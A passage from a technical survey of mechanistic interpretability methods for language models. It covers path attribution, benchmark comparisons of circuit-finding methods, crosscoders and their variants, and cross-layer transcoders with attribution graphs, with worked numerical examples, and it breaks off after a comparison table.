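The choice of contrasting prompt therefore partly determines what the scores measure. In the indirect object task, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Heads that only detect that a name should come next behave the same way on both prompts, so they get low scores. Heads that track which name was repeated get higher scores.

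### Scoring whole paths

The score of an edge combines every path that uses it. If we patch the edge between two MLP blocks, the second block's output changes, and that change travels on to every later layer. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, instead follow the change along one complete path from the input to the output. If Δ is the change that arrives at a component f on the path, and x is the component's original input, the change that it passes on is

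f(x + Δ) − f(x)

They pass this only to the next component on the path, and everything else keeps its original value.

Because there are too many paths to test them all, IPE starts at the output and works backward, extending a partial path only if its effect is above a threshold. This assumes that a complete path never matters more than the partial path it extends. It can fail when two strong paths share an ending and their effects cancel, because the shared ending then looks unimportant. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, IPE found 97.5% of the components in a circuit that researchers had worked out by hand, but only 47.6% of its edges.

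*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about cancellation. It uses integrated gradients to score each path through individual units. At each point on the line from a baseline input to the real one, the method multiplies together the gradients of all the steps along the path and the change in the input, then averages the results over the line. The scores of all the paths add up exactly to the difference between the outputs for the two inputs. Adding the scores of the paths through one unit gives that unit's contribution, so the same method works at every level of detail. These scores reflect the gates that switch between the baseline and the input, whereas the exact path sum takes the gates at one input as given.

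To find the strongest paths without listing them all, Liu and colleagues group paths by their first few units and calculate an upper limit on the score of any path in each group. They repeatedly split the group with the highest limit. Once a complete path scores higher than every remaining limit, it must be the strongest one left. This worked on a laptop for a network with about 10²⁸ paths, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of paths requested. The method isn't guaranteed to stay fast on other networks.

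In a network trained on MNIST, one first-layer unit was active on images of the digit 3 but had almost no effect on the score for 3. The 16,384 paths from the unit to that score made strong positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled, so patching or ablating the unit would suggest that it was irrelevant. Reproducing the unit's effects took similar numbers of paths and later units. The fraction of paths needed was about 100 times smaller than the fraction of units, but there are 128 times as many paths as units in a layer.

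Liu and colleagues also compare their scores with Shapley values, which average a path's patching effect over every combination of the other paths being patched or not. The two measures agree in the paper's small example, but not in general. For the two edges in the table above, the Shapley values are 2.1 and 0.9, compared with 2.0 and 1.0 for integrated gradients.

Other recent methods use complete paths to build better circuits. Picking the highest-scoring edges one by one can leave edges that connect to nothing, and *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* reports that keeping circuits connected improved recovery. *MINAR* (2026) ensures that circuits stay connected by adding a complete path from input to output each time. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) applies the idea to whole layers,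 passing information about a person or place through a few chosen layers, for example from layer 4 straight to layer 8, and filling the skipped layers with activations from a contrasting prompt. If the model still gives the right answer, the chosen layers are enough, though, as with the voting units, other layers might be too.

### Benchmark results

The main public comparison of these methods is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*. It covers indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, with four language models from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Each method submits circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upward. The benchmark overwrites everything outside a circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt and calculates

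recovery = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is the model's preference for the correct answer over the contrasting prompt's answer. Plotting recovery against circuit size gives a curve, and the benchmark reports two numbers from it. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components working against the correct answer can favor that answer more strongly than the full model does.

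The table gives baselines from the benchmark and results from a November 2025 shared task, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Each cell shows CPR, then CMD.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | Indirect objects, Qwen2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
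| Patching each edge | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Combined methods | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Improved edge selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| IPE (whole paths) | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

The best CPR scores came from Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, who averaged the edge scores from three gradient methods and one that learns which edges to remove. Nikankin and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they chose edges. They recalculated the scores on random resamples of the data and dropped edges whose scores changed sign. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 it did worse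 than plain EAP, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09.

Patching each edge individually measures its effect exactly, but on Qwen2.5 this method did worse than EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. The method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together.

The benchmark also shows how much the baseline matters. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with contrasting prompts and 0.29 with averages. IPE had a similar gap on this task, with a CMD of 0.02 when it replaced a path's signal with one from a contrasting prompt and 0.28 when it removed the signal. But the benchmark also uses contrasting prompts to test the circuits, which favors methods that use them to find circuits.

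IPE's poor results on Qwen2.5 are weak evidence about whether paths are good units of description. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges because a model with more layers has far more paths to cover. The benchmark also accepts only scores for edges or components, so they had to score each edge by summing the scores of the paths that used it. This discards the information about which edges belong to the same path.

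## Crosscoders, which learn one set of features for many layers

The paths in the last two sections run through the network's own units, heads and blocks. Many of these parts respond to several unrelated things, so even a short list of important paths can be hard to interpret. Like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a crosscoder works with learned features instead, but it learns one set of features for several layers.

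### Why features might span layers

Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced crosscoders in October 2024, partly because several layers may compute a feature jointly. Neighboring MLP blocks work almost in parallel, because both read nearly the same residual stream and add to it, although the later block also receives the earlier one's output. If a computation needs fewer steps than the network has layers, training can split one step between two blocks. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition.

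For example, suppose a unit in layer 5 outputs 1 when feature A or B is present, and a unit in layer 6 outputs 1 when feature A or C is present. Neither unit identifies A by itself, but a learned feature that reads both can compute ReLU(u₅ + u₆ − 1), which is 1 for A and 0 for B or C alone. This works as long as B and C rarely occur together. An SAE trained on one block's output lacks the other unit's value. The residual stream after layer 6 contains both blocks' outputs, so an SAE trained there has the information it needs. The argument for learning features across layers is therefore strongest for dictionaries that cover the outputs of separate blocks.

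The other reason was duplication, as in the first section's hypothetical example, where separate SAEs turned three persistent features into 13.

It isn't clear how common duplicates are. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs for neighboring layers of GPT-2 Small. They counted a feature as passed on if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of a feature at the next layer. A feature for the word "panic" had such a match at every step from layer 0 to layer 5. But more than half of the features at each layer had no match at the next, rising to 80% in later layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites a study that instead concluded that most features in the residual stream change little between layers.

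One test requires a correlation of 0.95, which is strict, while the other pairs each feature with exactly one feature at the next layer by comparing the SAEs' weights. Two SAEs can also divide the same information into different features. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the next SAE's reconstruction errors and found no sign of them. They suggest that these features had split or merged.

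### Encoder, decoder and loss

A crosscoder takes the activation vectors x₁, x₂, … that one token has at the chosen layers. Its encoder adds up contributions from all of them, and its decoder reconstructs each layer separately:

f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ E_ℓ x_ℓ + c)

x̂_ℓ = D_ℓ f + b_ℓ

Each feature therefore has a single activation per token, but its own decoder direction at every layer. Training minimizes

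Σ_ℓ ‖x_ℓ − x̂_ℓ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σ_ℓ ‖D_ℓ,ᵢ‖

where D_ℓ,ᵢ is feature i's decoder vector at layer ℓ. The loss has the same two parts as an SAE's, but the sparsity penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the total length of its decoder vectors. These lengths can vary, so a feature can be strong at some layers and absent from others.

Suppose a property has strength s at two layers, but points in the direction (1, 0) at the first and (0, 1) at the second. Separate SAEs for the two layers would need one feature each to represent it, while a crosscoder needs only one in total. That feature has encoder weights (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) and decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the first and second layers, respectively. Its activation is 0.5s + 0.5s = s, and both reconstructions are exact.

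The penalty is s × (1 + 1) = 2s, the same as for the two SAE features together. Sharing doesn't reduce the penalty, but it frees a place in the dictionary for another feature. Lindsey and colleagues could have joined the two decoder vectors into one and used its length, √2, which would have lowered the penalty to about 1.4s and encouraged features to span layers. They chose the sum of the lengths because it makes the loss comparable to that of SAEs and makes layer-specific features easier to find.

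Because a crosscoder feature has one activation for all layers, its relative strength at different layers depends only on the lengths of its decoder vectors and is the same for every input. If a network detects something at layer 4 in one sentence and at layer 9 in another, a single crosscoder feature cannot represent the difference.

### Acausal and causal versions

The version above is acausal because it uses the activations of late layers to help reconstruct those of early layers, but information in the network only moves forward. An acausal feature can describe what several layers have in common, but it may depend on information that was not yet available in the early layers. Lindsey and colleagues also describe versions that avoid this.

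| Version | What a feature reads | What a feature helps to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All the chosen layers | Reconstructions of the same layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | Reconstructions of that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | The residual stream at one layer | Predictions of later outputs, such as those of the MLP blocks from that layer onward |

A weakly causal feature helps reconstruct the vector it reads, whereas a strictly causal feature only predicts what the network computes from that vector. The strictly causal version for MLP outputs is the cross-layer transcoder, which researchers use to trace circuits.

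### Results for an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained acausal crosscoders on the residual stream of an 18-layer language model and compared them with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of features, the crosscoders had a substantially lower loss. This is evidence that the layers share a good deal of structure.

Each crosscoder feature has weights at all 18 layers, so training a crosscoder takes 18 times as much computation as training SAEs with the same total number of features. Crosscoders need fewer features, which offsets much of this difference, but at large compute budgets they still took about twice as much computation as SAEs to reach the same loss.

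Crosscoders had their clearest advantage over SAEs when Lindsey and colleagues counted how many features were active across the whole model for a given reconstruction error. Part of this advantage comes from how features are counted. If a property persists through all 18 layers, the SAEs need 18 active features for it, while the crosscoder may need only one. The shorter list is easier to read, but the crosscoder doesn't necessarily describe any single layer more simply.

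They also tried designs that use less compute. When each feature could cover only a window of neighboring layers, the loss improved steadily as the window grew, and no width gave most of the benefit for little compute. Weakly causal crosscoders were slightly more efficient to train than acausal ones and slightly less efficient than SAEs, but they needed three to four times as many features as acausal crosscoders to perform equally well.

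A shared dictionary may also work better for some layers than others. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a crosscoder with 1,536 features for a small model that writes stories. Its reconstructions scored above 0.9 at the first layer but only 0.13 at the last, on a scale where 1 means the model performs as well as the original and 0 means it performs as it does with all of the layer's features set to zero. This dictionary was only twice as wide as the residual stream, so a larger one might do better.

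### Feature drift

Most features in the 18-layer model were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it. The decline was often gradual, and many features had fairly long decoder vectors at most or all layers. This fits cross-layer superposition but doesn't establish it, because one layer could also produce a feature that later layers only amplify.

The decoder directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they still changed substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. Lindsey and colleagues call this feature drift. Some features kept nearly the same direction wherever they were strong, while others persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. In a separate experiment, the team trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP block and on the block's output. Many features appeared in both, often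 in rather different directions, so MLP blocks seem to pass on some features in new directions.

A feature's decoder direction can change between layers because the network adds new information alongside the feature, even if the original direction still carries it. Suppose a feature has the direction (1, 0) at one layer, and the next layer keeps it there but also writes (0, 1) whenever the feature is present. The crosscoder's best decoder vector at the second layer is then (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the original direction.

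Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, instead trained one SAE on the stream vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate example. Each feature therefore has one direction for all layers, but its activation can differ between them. They expected features to become active at some layer and stay active. Over ten million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but on any one token a feature was usually active at only one. For a typical feature, the variance of its activity across layers on a single token was 1% to 10% of the variance over all tokens.

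Drift could explain this result. If a property changes direction between layers, a different fixed-direction feature may become active, and a crosscoder would handle the change better. But the network may also compute the same property at different layers for different inputs, which a crosscoder feature cannot represent. Lawson and colleagues tried to remove drift by first applying a learned linear map to each layer's vectors to bring them closer to the last layer's coordinates. Features then stayed active across somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern remained, so drift that such a map can correct is not the whole explanation.

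Lawson and colleagues had started with a design similar to a crosscoder but abandoned it. They argue that early layers mostly represent the token itself and its position, while later layers represent more of the context, so it isn't obvious that one set of active features should describe both. They also wanted to see how a feature's activation changes from layer to layer, which is impossible when the feature has a single activation for all layers.

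Connecting separate SAEs afterward by comparing directions can reveal a copied feature, but it misses most of the combinations that produce or change one. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied how a feature in the stream and a feature in the next MLP block's output together lead to a feature in the resulting stream. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, they found 38,125 combinations in which removing the MLP feature strongly changed the resulting one. In 88% of these, neither earlier feature pointed in nearly the same direction as the result (both cosine similarities were below 0.7). The figure was 54% in a less complete test on Gemma 3.

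### How many layers a feature depends on

A long decoder vector at some layer shows that the feature helps to reconstruct that layer. It doesn't show that the layer affects the feature's activation. In May 2026, Demou and colleagues proposed separate measures for the two. The first is

norm coherence = Σ_ℓ N_ℓ / max_ℓ N_ℓ

where N_ℓ is the length of the feature's decoder vector at layer ℓ. For the second, they replace one layer's vector with zeros at the crosscoder's input, leave the other layers as they were, and recompute the feature's activation:

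S_ℓ = average of |f − f without layer ℓ| / f

functional coherence = Σ_ℓ S_ℓ / max_ℓ S_ℓ

Both measures are 1 if only one layer counts, and equal the number of layers if all count equally.

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of four language models. They used BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch, an average of 64 per token, instead of penalizing activations. For Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of 8, but functional coherence was only about 2. They conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers, and that earlier researchers missed this because they looked only at decoder lengths.

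A feature can have a functional coherence of about 2 without using exactly two layers. If zeroing one layer changes the activation by 80% and zeroing each of the other seven changes it by 10%, the result is (0.8 + 0.7) / 0.8, or about 1.9. A low value can also come from the crosscoder's design rather than a fault. In a weakly causal crosscoder, every feature reads from one layer, so its functional coherence is exactly 1, even if it helps to reconstruct all the later layers.

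### Factorized and masked crosscoders

Demou and colleagues' remedy, the fmxcoder, makes two changes. The first is to factorize the weights. In a standard crosscoder, a feature's weights at one layer are independent of its weights at the others. In the simpler of two factorized designs, the encoder weight from coordinate j of layer ℓ to feature i is

E_jiℓ = Σᵣ W_jr U_ir V_ℓr

Each term r combines a direction in the stream (W), how much each feature uses it (U), and a profile over the layers (V). All features share the same profiles, so a training step that adjusts one feature at one layer also affects other layers and features. The decoder has the same form. The main experiments use a more flexible design called a tensor ring, which assigns a small matrix to each coordinate, each feature and each layer. Multiplying the three matrices and summing the product's diagonal gives the weight.

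The second change is to mask layers during training. For every token, each layer's input to the encoder has a 5% chance of being set to zero, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens lose at least one layer. A feature that relies on a single layer fails whenever that layer is missing, so training favors features that draw on several.

The table compares the tensor-ring fmxcoders with standard crosscoders and SAEs. Each cell shows the mean squared reconstruction error (lower is better), followed by the average F1 score in percent on six classification tasks (higher is better). F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases that are detected. The classifier for each task used only the feature that best separated the classes on training data.

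| Model | Per-layer SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorized | Factorized and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 0.53 / 65.7 | 0.64 / 67.6 | 0.32 / 78.3 | 0.33 / 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 / 65.0 | 0.05 / 47.4 | 0.03 / 74.3 | 0.03 / 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.22 / 64.6 | 0.31 / 47.0 | 0.22 / 78.4 | 0.23 / 71.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.58 / 64.8 | 3.29 / 51.2 | 2.03 / 81.9 | 2.07 / 73.0 |

On every model, both fmxcoders had lower errors than the standard crosscoder and higher F1 scores than both the standard crosscoder and the SAEs. The SAEs had the lowest error on Gemma2-2B.

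The best F1 scores came from factorization without masking, which left functional coherence at about 2. Masking roughly doubled functional coherence but lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points. When Demou and colleagues tried several masking rates on Pythia-410M, higher rates kept raising coherence, to about 4 at a rate of 10%, while F1 fell by up to 14 points. So a better probing score is not evidence that a feature spans more layers. The F1 gain of 10 to 30 points reported in their summary comes from the unmasked version, while the doubling of coherence comes from the masked version, whose F1 gain was 6 to 24 points.

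The standard crosscoder had a higher F1 than the SAEs on GPT2-Small, 67.6 against 65.7, but trailed them by 13 to 18 points on the three larger models. Its lead on GPT2-Small came from one task, recognizing the language of European Parliament proceedings, where it scored 85.0 and the SAEs 67.4. On the other five tasks, it averaged 64.2 and the SAEs 65.4. These figures come from single training runs, so small differences may not be reliable.

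The standard crosscoder's poor results probably reflect its training more than the limits of what such a model can represent. Multiplying out an fmxcoder's factors gives an ordinary set of crosscoder weights, so a standard crosscoder could in principle reach the same reconstruction error. Factorization also saves few parameters here. For Pythia-410M, each feature has a matrix of 302 × 27 = 8,154 numbers in the fmxcoder's encoder, compared with 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 weights in the standard one. The shared factors apparently make good weights easier to find during training. Demou and colleagues used the same training settings for both, and other settings might have narrowed the gap.

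### Whether zeroing a layer is a fair test

Neighboring layers of the residual stream carry much of the same information. Lawson and colleagues found that the activation vectors of adjacent layers are more similar in larger models. Inside a network, such redundancy can hide a component's importance, because other components can make up for its loss. A crosscoder's encoder can't compensate this way, because it sums the layers' contributions, and zeroing a layer removes exactly what that layer contributed.

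When layers carry redundant information, different encoder weights can give the same training loss. Suppose that all eight layers carry a property with the same strength, s. One encoder reads only the first layer, with a weight of 1, and another reads every layer, with a weight of 1/8 each. Both give an activation of s on every input and can use the same decoder, so their losses are identical. But functional coherence is 1 for the first encoder and 8 for the second. It depends on which layers the encoder uses, so a low value doesn't mean that the other layers lack the property.

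Masking breaks this tie in favor of the second encoder, which loses only an eighth of its activation when a layer is missing. But masking also trains the crosscoder on the same operation that functional coherence measures, so we would expect a higher score, which doesn't by itself show that the crosscoder has found different features.

Replacing a layer's values with zero can also distort the results. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that overwriting a value can both delete information and insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. They searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage to a model's predictions. For the median component of GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task, this constant did 11% as much damage as zeroing. They replaced components of the network rather than a crosscoder's inputs, but zeroing a crosscoder's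 input can cause a similar problem. If the encoder's bias offsets a constant in a layer's activations, zeroing the layer removes that constant and can switch a feature off, even though the layer carries no information about the input. The comparison also favors masked crosscoders over standard ones, because only the masked ones were trained with zeroed layers.

Thresholds can raise the score instead. If a feature's sum is barely above the threshold, removing any layer with a small positive contribution turns the feature off, so a minor layer looks as important as a major one.

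Replacing a layer's vector with its average would avoid some of these problems, which is why *The Communication Map of a Transformer* uses averages to ablate attention heads. One could also find out where the network holds a property by training a separate linear readout at each layer to predict the crosscoder feature's activation. If the readouts worked equally well at all eight layers, the property would be available at all of them, whichever ones the encoder used.

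The features' meanings provide some evidence that doesn't depend on zeroing to identify useful features. Demou and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each feature stood for a concept or a surface pattern, based on the tokens that activated it most strongly. The masked fmxcoders had 3 to 13 times as many concept features as the standard crosscoders. On Gemma2-2B, the number rose from 405 to 3,319 out of 16,384. Features with high functional coherence included those for US states and cities and for verbs of advocacy, while those with low coherence included digits and closing brackets. However, Demou and colleagues report no such counts for the unmasked fmxcoders, so the increase could come from factorization alone. They also caution that the judge is not always reliable.

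### Comparing two models

A crosscoder can also learn shared features for two models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning (further training for a particular use). If a feature's decoder vector is long for one model and nearly zero for the other, the feature seems to be specific to the first. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the usual sparsity penalty can make a concept that both models represent look specific to one, and that BatchTopK largely prevents this. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that features specific to one model also tend to be active more often than shared features, and on inputs unrelated to one another. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, report that many supposedly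 shared features of two separately trained models had unrelated decoder directions. They interpret this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share. But separately trained models have no common coordinates, so even a feature that they do share could have unrelated directions in the two.

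## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

The crosscoders in the last section reconstruct activation vectors, so they show which features are present but not how the network computes them. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP block's output from its input, using a layer of sparse features in between. Researchers can replace the block's own units with these features and build an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt contribute to one another and to the network's output.

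### Per-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) covers a single MLP block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, build it like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but train it to predict the MLP's output instead of reconstructing its own input. For an MLP input x, training minimizes

‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where ŷ is the prediction and zᵢ is the activation of feature i. The difference from an SAE matters for tracing. To follow an SAE feature's effect through an MLP block, one has to account for thousands of units, each with its own gate, and the answer holds only for one input. With transcoders, the direct contribution of feature s to a later feature t on the same token is

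zₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

where dₛ is the decoder direction of s and eₜ is the encoder direction of t. The first factor depends on the input, while the second depends only on the weights, so researchers can study it without running the model. For example, they can check which token embeddings line up best with a feature's encoder direction. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish surnames.

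Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's.

### The cross-layer version

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can write to several layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If xₗ is the residual stream entering the MLP at layer l, and yₗ is that MLP's output, then

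aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖ→ₗ aₖ, summed over all layers k up to and including l

JumpReLU passes a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and outputs zero otherwise. Training minimizes

Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σ tanh(C ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

where the second sum covers the features at all layers, C is a constant, and dᵢ joins all of feature i's decoder vectors into one long vector. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty is closer to a count of active features than a plain sum would be.

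The penalty also favors features that span layers. The crosscoder loss penalized a shared feature as much as two separate ones. Here, the penalty is nearly 2λ for two separate features that are both strongly active, but nearly λ for one feature that writes to both layers. So when CLTs learn features with outputs at many layers, this is weak evidence that the network itself treats them as single units.

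Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. With the same number of features, a CLT for a model with L layers has about L/2 times as many decoder weights as PLTs, or roughly nine times as many for 18 layers. But CLTs need fewer features, and with the same training compute they matched or outperformed PLTs, depending on the measure.

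### Replacement models

Replacing every MLP block with the CLT's predictions gives a replacement model. Its attention heads work as usual, but errors at an early layer change the inputs to later features, so errors can build up. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Replacement models built from PLTs, or from the original neurons with weak activations set to zero, matched the original model less often.

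The later *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is less favorable to transcoders. It tested them against several sparse versions of the original neurons, and its subtitle claims that many transcoder features are neurons in disguise.

The transcoders' reconstruction error fell between those of two of these versions. But replacing the MLP blocks with transcoders changed the model's predictions more than using any of the neuron versions did.

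To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which corrects the CLT's mistakes on that prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization factors.
2. At every layer and token, add the CLT's error, yₗ − ŷₗ, as a constant.
3. Hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their recorded values.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, this holds only for the given prompt, because the error terms are specific to that prompt. The match is also no evidence that the CLT is good, since the error terms would correct the output of even a CLT with random weights.

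Only the features' own thresholds are still nonlinear, so each feature's input, before its threshold, is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The path sums for ReLU networks used the same idea, but their terms ran through the network's own units.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's token embeddings, the active features at each token, the error terms, and the most likely output tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

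A(s→t) = aₛ Σₗ dₛ,ₗ · Jₗ eₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ,ₗ is its decoder vector for layer l, and eₜ is the encoder direction of t. The sum runs from the layer of s to the last layer before t. The matrix Jₗ adds up every route from layer l to t through residual connections and attention heads, using the recorded attention weights.

Suppose s is at layer 3 with an activation of 2, t is at layer 5 on the same token, and no attention head connects them. If the decoder vectors of s for layers 3 and 4 have inner products of 0.5 and 0.25 with the encoder direction of t, the edge weight is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The decoder vector for layer 5 isn't included because t reads the residual stream before that layer's MLP adds its output. If t also receives −0.4 from another feature and 0.2 from an error term, its total input is 1.3. This is above its threshold of 1, so t has an activation of 1.3.

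Part of each edge depends only on the weights, as with PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues found it difficult to use this part to read a circuit that holds for all prompts, because many of the largest weights connected features that were never active together in their data. Such connections probably have no effect in practice. Weighting the connections by how often both features were active made them easier to interpret.

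### Influence along all paths

A feature can affect the output through many chains of edges. To measure its total influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide each node's incoming edges by their total. If A is the matrix of the resulting numbers, A² covers paths of two edges, A³ covers paths of three, and so on. The influence over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

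where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because the graph has no loops.

Suppose a feature receives 3 from a token and 1 from an error term, and the output receives 6 from the feature and −2 directly from the token. After the division, the feature receives 0.75 from the token and 0.25 from the error term, and the output receives 0.75 from the feature and 0.25 directly from the token. The token's influence on the output is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.81. The error term's influence is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19.

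Two scores measure how much of the graph runs through features instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts from tokens, which is 0.81 here. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, weighted by the node's influence. That share is 1 for the output, which has a weight of 1, and 0.75 for the feature, which has a weight of 0.75, so the score is 0.89. A path that is explained only near the output counts partly toward completeness, but it doesn't count toward the replacement score, which includes only paths explained all the way back to the tokens.

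Because influence is calculated with absolute values, it measures how strongly a node is connected to the output but not whether the node raises or lowers that output. Two large paths can both look important even if they cancel each other out.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one prompt, the default setting gave a graph with 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while keeping 95% of the influence gave 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

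### An invented acronym

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its attribution graph has three main routes, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position, such as D in first place or A in second. These then activate features that promote the whole of "DAG". Features that respond to being inside an acronym also raise the score for "DAG". The word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where attention heads attend, which the graph doesn't show.

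Each step in this account is a group of features called a supernode. For instance, three features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters on this prompt, so the researchers grouped the three by hand. Such groups are often necessary because individual features can be very specific. When the researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them.

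The graph was tested by changing features in the original model. Setting the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" to the negative of their normal values weakened the features that promote words starting with "DA". Doing the same to the feature for A as the second letter had a minor effect on the output, but a change five times as large had a clear effect.

In these experiments, adding a CLT feature's decoder vector at each layer it writes to could count its effect twice, because later layers may already respond to the change at earlier ones. Ameisen and colleagues instead compute the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them fixed. From the end of that range, the model runs normally except that its attention patterns stay frozen. Under these conditions, an experiment will confirm a direct edge almost automatically because it repeats the same linear calculation, so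 a meaningful test must check whether changing one feature has the expected effect two or more edges away.

### Adding two numbers

Addition shows why such chains can be necessary. For "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers inhibited the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit.

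The graph also contains intermediate features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why at least one layer of features must come between the two numbers and their sum. If a feature were computed directly from the two numbers, its input before thresholding would be one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature were active for both of the first pair, it would have to be active for at least one of the second pair, so it could not respond only to sums of 5.

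### Shorter paths and the Copenhagen chain

The table compares graphs from a CLT and from PLTs with 10 million features in total. Each row comes from a single prompt, so the numbers are examples and not averages.

| Measure | Prompt | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | Capital-city analogy | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | Text about patent examiners | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | Text about patent examiners | 0.80 | 0.78 |

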